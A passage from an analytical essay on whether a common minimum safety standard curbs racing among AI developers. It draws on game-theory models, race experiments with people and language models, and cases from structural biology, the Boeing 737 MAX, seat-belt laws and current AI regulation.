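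Firms hold back for a different reason when tests are weak and the advantage of going first is small. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 12.5 percent, tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each earns a profit of 0.21. If only one releases, it earns 0.15 and the other earns 0.35, because the other learns from its rival's experience whether its own system is safe. One release would raise their joint profit from 0.43 to 0.50, but neither firm wants to take the risk of releasing first.

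That reluctance costs the firms money, but it may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and the two periods count about equally, neither firm should release before testing. In that case, a testing requirement would stop firms from racing without affecting those already waiting.

They first advise governments to set damages at a level that reflects the harm and the benefits to others. They also suggest reducing the advantage of going first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They doubt that governments can do much about these underlying causes, and think that direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be needed to prevent premature release. They add that international competition makes such rules hard to put in place.

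Their model leaves out how much firms spend on safety, which they call an important topic for later work. It therefore supports a rule on release dates but doesn't show how firms would respond to a minimum standard for safety work.

### Use before release

All these rules apply when a system reaches customers, but a developer can use it before then. Under Qi's standard of 0.93, each firm has a system with a quality of 0.63 on its own computers for more than a year and a half before the firm may sell it. Choi and colleagues point out that a company with better internal models than its competitors develops its next model faster, and they count this as a source of first-mover advantage. A release standard does not reduce that advantage, or any danger that comes from training or using a system inside the company.

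Keeping systems in-house may reduce one source of pressure. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games*, found that firms are less afraid of preemption when they can't see their rivals' progress, so they wait longer to disclose an innovation, but leaks make them disclose sooner. A regulator that published each firm's test scores as they came in could also hurry firms, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that openness about capabilities can make a race safer once a minimum standard is in place.

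Release can also happen in stages. Qi's model favours a narrow release first, so that a firm can learn about the risks, but the stages become fewer and shorter as the first firm's market share grows. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies systems that could help attackers as well as defenders. Depending on the costs of delay, the best policy may be to withhold the system, to give some users access while attackers are still shut out, or to release it at once. A release standard therefore has to define what counts as a release. If it covers only general sale, a company could give its largest customers early access and gain a first-mover advantage before the standard applied.

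## When developers hold back if their rivals do

Most of the firms described so far do better by cutting corners or hurrying, whatever their rivals do. But a firm that is worried enough about a disaster may prefer to be careful as long as its rivals are too, and cut corners only because it expects them to. A safety floor works much better on such a firm, because the firm no longer expects its rivals to cut corners.

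### Skimping for gain and skimping from fear

The two-firm example becomes a case of this kind if one careless firm is enough to create most of the danger. In this version, the prize, the costs and the chances of winning are unchanged, but the chance of disaster is 10 percent if both firms comply, 40 percent if one skimps and 50 percent if both do. The table compares A's payoffs with those in the original example, where the chances of disaster were 10, 20 and 30 percent.

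| | Original example | One careless firm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 80 | 80 |
| A complies, B skimps | 46 | 32 |
| A skimps, B complies | 104 | 78 |
| Both skimp | 70 | 50 |

In the original example, a prisoner's dilemma, A gains 24 by skimping, whatever B does. In the new example, A does best by copying B. If B complies, A gets 80 by complying and 78 by skimping. If B skimps, A gets 50 by skimping and 32 by complying, because complying makes A fall behind without making a disaster much less likely. So there are two equilibria, one in which both firms comply and one in which both skimp. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

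An enforced floor gives both firms 80 in either game, but their motives differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, A skimped to gain ground on B, and it will still try to gain ground in ways the floor doesn't cover. In the assurance game, A skimped because it feared B would. Once A is sure that B has to comply, it wants to comply too.

In the assurance game, the floor doesn't need perfect enforcement either. Suppose a regulator catches only some offenders, so that a firm that skimps expects to lose 8 in fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm still gains 16 by skimping, so both firms keep doing it. In the assurance game, A complies if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to comply, down from more than 90 percent before the fine.

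Even with a floor on safety work, the choice of whether to hurry can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which each firm holds back if it expects the other to. It was a prisoner's dilemma when both firms complied and each firm that hurried added two points of danger. Suppose instead that the first firm to hurry adds 10 points and the second adds only 2 more. A then gets 80 if neither hurries, 78 if only A hurries, 62 if only B hurries and 68 if both do. Each firm will hold back if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will, but a floor on safety work doesn't make it that sure.

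If firms think the danger is small, they may not want a common safety rule. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players earn 2 each in a single round and two safe players earn 1 each. Unsafe play is therefore better for the pair as well as for each player alone, which game theorists call a Deadlock game. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each if no disaster strikes. Mutual safety is therefore better only if an unsafe player's chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. Firms that put the chance lower would have no reason to ask for a common rule.

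Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes AI competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, which it identifies as central to the case for racing. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race.

Developers' public statements do little to settle whether they would hold back if their rivals did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, since it gets 80 when both firms comply and 70 when both skimp. The two games differ in whether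 a firm would still pause if it knew that its rivals had paused and it could carry on unnoticed, and a public interview is a poor way to find that out.

### How much trust restraint needs

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperation. Call A's payoffs in the four rows of the table a, b, c and d, from top to bottom, and let p be the chance that A gives to B complying. A complies if

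p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by not being careful, however likely its rival is to be careful. In the assurance game, being careful is the better choice only if the rival is more than 90 percent likely to be careful too. Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more when nobody is careful.

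In the assurance game, raising a or lowering c by 10 reduces the trust that A needs from 90 to 60 percent, while raising b or lowering d by 10 reduces it only to 80 percent. None of these changes gives A a reason to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma, where a would have to rise or c fall by more than 24. Askell and colleagues note more generally that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

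They say regulation either removes the option of skimping on safety or makes it less rewarding through fines, which lowers c and d. They add that companies can agree not to compete on safety and still compete on research.

Developers also have to believe that their rivals will keep to a safety floor. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes that American industries set up to regulate themselves, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and punish violations, while the chemical scheme had no such regulator.

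Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, since a company that exploits a careful rival today may face retaliation later. Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, and both trust and distrust can then reinforce themselves. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. They also acknowledge that companies can be partly careful or fall short without meaning to, and that a vague agreement makes it hard to tell who has broken it.

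### Keeping pace with safety

A race that lasts for years can have the same two equilibria. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time. A disaster can happen only while the leader's capability is above a safety threshold, whereas in Gan's model every firm adds to the hazard. The threshold represents progress in alignment research and institutions, and it rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

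Before a disaster, a firm's yearly profit is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount the future at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they move at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. For each unit of current yearly profit, that future is worth

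1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the hazard, λ, may end them. A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, without naming a unit of time. If the unit is ten years, the yearly figures are α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.3, and g is still half of full speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth. Pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profit. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, racing is worth 1 / (0.3 + 0.09 − 0.1) ≈ 3.45 years, so both firms prefer to pace.

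But each firm chooses for itself whether to pace. Fudenberg and Koh compare always racing with pacing, in which a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. They prove that, of these two strategies, only racing can be an equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Between that level and (1 − g)α, either can be an equilibrium, and above (1 − g)α, only pacing can. In the example, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year.

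| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for preferring joint pacing because any firm can get at least the joint-racing payoff by racing alone. A firm that races sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more to the firms than joint pacing, they can't sustain pacing.

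The upper cutoff depends on what a leader does when its rival will never slow down. If the leader slows down for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β doesn't matter. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't, so everyone racing is no longer an equilibrium.

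Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader on the threshold with its rival a year of racing behind, where the danger reduces the payoff from racing as much as a constant 9 percent hazard would. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after two years. If both firms then race, the leader's payoff is 3.40, compared with 3.45 from racing all along. If the rival paces as well, the same formulas give the leader 3.70. The leader therefore risks 0.05 for a possible gain of 0.25, and should pace if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 percent likely to do the same.

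Firms already well past the threshold may not pause even if they trust each other. In this model, their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 9 percent, two evenly matched firms prefer racing to pausing unless the threshold will reach them within about 15 months. An agreement that would have worked early may therefore fail if the firms wait too long to make it.

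### What a cost rule can change

Development has no direct cost in this model. Firms race because capability earns them money, and they hold back because a disaster would end those earnings. A safety levy that took the same percentage of both firms' profits would reduce every payoff in the table by the same proportion. Both cutoffs would stay the same, so the levy would not remove the incentive to race.

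The firms' behaviour depends instead on how dangerous they think the technology is, how fast safety advances, and how quickly each can see what the other is doing. A safety floor could affect all three. Fudenberg and Koh don't study one, so what follows is inferred from their formulas.

If a floor makes every firm do more safety research, and this raises g from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 3 and 6 percent. At a hazard of 9 percent, racing is a possible equilibrium without the floor, but with it pacing is the only one.

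A floor could also lead firms to race. Suppose it makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, cutting the annual hazard from 9 to 4 percent, but doesn't speed up safety research. Racing is then worth 4.17 years of profit, while pacing is still worth 4. Firms that had been pacing at no risk would start racing at a risk of 4 percent a year, so the floor would make the world more dangerous even though it made the technology safer at each level of capability.

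Whether racing can remain an equilibrium when safety progress is very fast depends on how the hazard rises. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as firms pass the threshold, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as g approaches 1, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium, because faster safety progress also means that a racing firm moves past the threshold more slowly and takes on less risk. With the yearly figures above, racing remains an equilibrium in the limit if each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds less than 4 percentage points to the hazard.

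In the model, both firms agree on the hazard, but real developers do not. If one firm thinks it is 3 percent and the other thinks it is 9 percent, the more optimistic firm expects to do better by racing than by pacing, so its rival can't count on it to slow down. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that companies that underrate the risks make cooperation harder, because cautious companies then don't expect others to reciprocate. Persuading the least worried developer that the danger is real may therefore do more to discourage racing than equalizing safety costs.

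### Seeing what rivals have built

Firms can also pace by agreeing, openly or not, that both will race forever if either speeds up. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that it works when pacing is worth more than racing and racing would be a believable response. But each firm has to notice when the other speeds up, which is hard because firms usually have systems that outsiders haven't seen.

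To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a system becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond. How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the same yearly figures and a constant hazard, their formulas give these limits:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can still pace |
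|---|---|
| 3% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 12% | Any |

Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. In this version the firms also plan in advance, so a firm that slowed down alone would gain nothing if its rival had already decided to race.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to be careful about promoting openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can stop development only once, and permanently, and the danger comes from developing systems, not from using them. A firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay, and it suspects that the rival may be the kind that would never stop. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

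When firms partly trust each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can encourage racing, although learning sooner still can rule out racing forever. Suppose the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year, each firm is 10 percent sure that its rival would stop for good reason, and the other values are from Fudenberg and Koh's example. If a firm takes an average of two years to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both stop at once. If the average is 15 months, the only equilibria are ones in which both race, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop without it. If it is nine months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a sensible rival to follow soon enough.

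There is evidence that outsiders see much less than companies have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before release, although the company may have long been using earlier versions internally. Apollo tests AI systems for a living and wants deeper access, so it has an interest in saying this. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times when recent unreleased models are included. A rival that watched only public releases would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

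Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag, and mention METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had seen test scores for unreleased models, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

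His concern is reasonable, but in the model, rivals only need to know how far a company has got, and soon enough to respond. They don't need to know how it goes faster. An evaluator could publish a monthly capability score for the company's strongest internal system without explaining how the company built it, and that would still help a rival judge whether to hurry.

Other companies may offer less access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, after Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judges that they fall short of the pledge. If one company is open and its rival is not, only the rival can speed up unnoticed.

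### How a floor could help firms choose restraint

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a floor might help firms settle on pacing. This is an inference from the models, and no study covered here tests it.

One way is to supply information. A rule requiring companies to test their strongest internal systems on a fixed schedule and report the results would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would have to cover systems from the time companies start using them internally, because a rule that applied only at release would leave the lag unchanged. In the example, such reporting would matter a lot at a hazard of 6 percent, where firms keep pacing with a lag of 10 months but not with a lag of a year. It would have no effect at 3 percent, where firms prefer to race even with perfect information.

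The floor could also give firms a common date to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping together at a known time takes less trust than stopping first and hoping that the rival follows. In its example with a two-year delay in news, a firm needs to be only about 9 percent sure of its rival to stop on a common date, but about 17 percent sure to stop first. A law that takes effect for everyone on the same day sets that date, so the companies don't have to negotiate one. But the law has to limit speed from that date. If it only requires more safety work, each firm learns that its rival will do the work but not how fast the rival will go.

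Compliance with a compulsory rule is also weak evidence of a company's intentions, since even a company that would never slow down voluntarily has to comply. A company that slows down before any law requires it gives its rivals better evidence that it would reciprocate, but it risks being the only one to do so.

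## How people behave in races under equal rules

Models show what competitors would do under a safety floor if they reasoned as the models assume. Two experiments that put people, and then language models, into a simplified AI race provide some evidence about real behaviour. More comes from how scientists, aircraft makers and drivers have behaved under rules that applied to everyone in their group.

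### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe, which took them 1.5 steps. Under the payoffs, which come from the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues, each player earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

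The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept their small earnings from each round and faced no setback.

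The table shows the points a player can expect from making the same choice in every round, and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
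| Unsafe choices people made | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player who must make one choice for the whole race is in an assurance game, where Safe is the best response to a Safe rival. People facing those risks still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and they were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

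The experimenters had planned only the comparison between 60 and 90 percent. They added the 10 percent group later and found more Unsafe play there, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups differed in nationality, as South Africans made up 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group and 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group.

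One reason players might take risks even when the risk is 90 percent is that a tiny lead wins the whole prize. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium in this game when players can change their choice between rounds. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only equilibrium that keeps both players Safe has each player start Safe and then copy the other's last move. This equilibrium exists at 90 percent risk but not at 60 or 10.

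If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would turn an even chance into 70 percent. If players were reacting to their rivals, this would support the equal-cost argument, because a floor that kept the rival Safe would remove the provocation. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would produce the same pattern without anyone reacting. The experimenters' preplanned analysis accounts for such differences by giving each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.3 for a player who had just played Safe, compared with 1.9 without the baselines. The smaller effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

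The evidence on trailing is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, leaders took slightly more risks than those trailing. The experimenters acknowledge that they found all of this by exploring the data after their planned tests had found nothing.

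If trailing does make people reckless, a floor would stop a laggard from catching up by skimping, but not in other ways.

The game is a limited guide to how AI companies behave. Two players raced for a £2 prize over about ten rounds. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, so a player could escape the danger by losing. Players had reason to fear a rival's recklessness only because they might lose the prize, whereas the case for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on a disaster that hurts everyone.

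### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often six of their seven models, and the people in the original experiment, chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. A statistical model predicts a player's next choice from five facts about the race, and the last column shows how much of that prediction depends on the rival's last move.

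| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano took risks about as often as people did but paid little attention to its rival, so similar averages can come from quite different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 seems to react to its rival, but its choices depended almost entirely on the level of risk. It nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when the risk was high. That is close to the best policy for the pair, which is easier for a model to reach with a copy of itself than with a stranger.

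People differed from each other much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar moves and found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. People were also much less sensitive to risk than theory predicts. In the reference version of Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model, players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, but people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time.

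Describing the company's executive in the instructions as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised the models' Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk attitudes measured before the race predicted almost nothing about how they played. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time.

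Other races in the same study had three, four or five players. Contest models predict more racing when there are more rivals, but GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction. I would put little weight on any of these simulations as a guide to how AI companies would behave.

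Neither experiment tested a mandatory minimum level of safety. Safety cost every player the same, but no one was required to choose it. A test would require a random half of the pairs to play Safe in every round. All players could still pay for extra steps that raise the chance of a setback for both players in the pair. If the equal-cost argument holds for speed as well as safety, the pairs required to play Safe would buy fewer extra steps than the other pairs. If players instead offset the added safety by taking other risks, those pairs would buy more.

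### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists race to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this race in *Race to the Bottom*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Journals and funders generally require structural biologists to deposit their results there, according to Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly reviews. Everyone therefore faces the same disclosure rule. The archive also scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so anyone can see who did careful work.

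Scientists can expect more credit for solving some protein structures than others. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential credit from what scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had written about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of this estimate with structures at the 10th.

Promising protein structures were over 60 percent more likely than less promising ones to be the subject of a race between teams, although even their chance was only about 10 percent. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner (11 percent of the usual time), but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

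Hill and Stein find that adjusting for a protein's size and complexity reduces the quality gap by only 10 percent, so the gap is probably not mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. The same scientist also does worse work on promising proteins than on others, so the gap doesn't come from careless scientists choosing promising proteins. In a survey experiment, researchers who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

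The study's best evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. Only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four fifths of other scientists' structures. These groups have less to gain from being first, and the link between a protein's promise and a low-quality structure is weaker among them. If the difficulty of promising proteins explained the whole link, it should have been just as strong for these groups.

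Scientists cut corners in this race even though the prize is fairly modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lose a race get 21 percent fewer citations, and in their 2023 draft they describe these contests as "not winner-take-all." If the leading AI developer stands to gain much more, developers should be more tempted to cut corners.

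The case shows that equal disclosure does not stop a race from lowering quality, even when anyone can look up the quality scores. That matters for laws like SB 53, which mostly require disclosure. But the case doesn't show what a minimum quality standard would do, because the duty to deposit a structure doesn't set one.

The damage could also be repaired. Later teams usually produced a better protein structure, and Hill and Stein put the cost of this extra work at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. The models of AI races in earlier sections are about disasters that cannot be repaired.

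### An aircraft that met the rules

Aircraft makers come closer to having a shared minimum safety standard. No manufacturer, including Airbus and Boeing, can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Boeing produced the 737 MAX under those rules. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

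In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave false readings to new flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software used only one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames engineering mistakes, Boeing's management, the FAA and competition from a new Airbus model, the A320neo. The committee found that this competitive pressure led to "extensive efforts to cut costs" and to keep the programme on schedule. AirInsight, which covers the aviation industry, gives reduced hours for testing cockpit systems as an example. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, told reporters that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults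 Boeing and FAA failures*.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the report's finding about pressure from Airbus relies on newspaper articles by non-specialists. Democratic committee staff wrote the report, and no one can observe how Boeing would have designed the plane without a rival. But the committee also had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews to draw on.

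If the committee is right about the pressure, a minimum safety standard that applied to both companies did not stop one of them from rushing, and the two could still compete on schedule, among other things.

Another explanation is that the safety floor was weak. The committee describes "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and says the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice, the regulations needed repair. So the case cannot separate the effect of competition under a good floor from the effect of a bad floor. It is better evidence for the warning that companies may comply only on paper. AI regulators would probably find that problem harder than the FAA did, since the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and knew what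 a safe one looked like.

The most famous failure of aviation rules is also a poor basis for judging them. The committee itself calls the two crashes extraordinary given the "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades." Airlines and manufacturers made those advances while competing hard under common rules. Better technology and the fear of losing passengers must have contributed too, so the rules were not the only cause, but the record is hard to reconcile with the view that competitors always undo what a minimum safety standard achieves.

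### Safer cars and faster drivers

Since Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), economists have argued about whether people offset safety rules by taking more risks. In the 1960s, the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled nearly all of this gain, partly by driving more dangerously. His figures over time suggested that the devices saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. This pattern did not appear when he compared places instead of years.

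If Peltzman was right, a safety floor could do no good and could even harm bystanders. But later work on seat belt laws found that a rule applied to everyone did make people safer. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that passed these laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but there was no significant increase in their deaths.

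Racing drivers, unlike ordinary drivers, are trying to beat each other. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). As the cars became safer over the years, drivers raced more recklessly. This offset part of the added protection, but drivers were still safer overall.

That is roughly what Gan's model predicts for AI developers, who race faster when safety research improves but cancel only part of the gain. The agreement is suggestive, but the two cases work differently. A stock-car driver who trusts his car can take a corner faster without extra resources, while an AI developer needs more compute to go faster, and a floor may have taken some of that compute away.

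The studies of drivers also suggest which safety rules are most likely to cause offsetting. A seat belt protects the person who decides how fast to drive, so it makes driving fast less dangerous for them. Some AI safety rules would work the same way. If a rule makes a developer less likely to lose control of its own systems, the developer has less to fear from hurrying. A rule that mainly protects other people, such as one requiring chatbots to refuse to help with fraud, reduces the developer's own risk much less and so gives it less reason to speed up. But the developer also has less reason to comply with such a rule, so enforcement matters more. Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws worked better where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt than where they needed another reason to pull the car over.

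## AI developers' conduct under common rules

By December 2026, AI developers worked under several sets of common rules. These required disclosure, testing and audits, but none limited how fast a company could make its systems more capable. Some developers slowed down anyway for weeks at a time.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Start | What developers must do | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
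| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Document their models. For the most capable ones, also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep them secure | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents | None |
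| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Signed 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a minimum safety standard, because companies with the most capable models must reduce serious risks as well as describe them. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lets each company set its own limits. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

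Under California's SB 53, each company writes its own safety plan and the state can fine it for breaking that plan, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy the law, alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company will submit one document to comply and keep another "for real". A kinder explanation is that Anthropic wanted to aim higher than the law required without risking a fine if it fell short. Either way, California can enforce only the less ambitious document.

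Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories may not bear equal costs. The accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing, so one company can choose a stricter auditor than another, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which might later become law.

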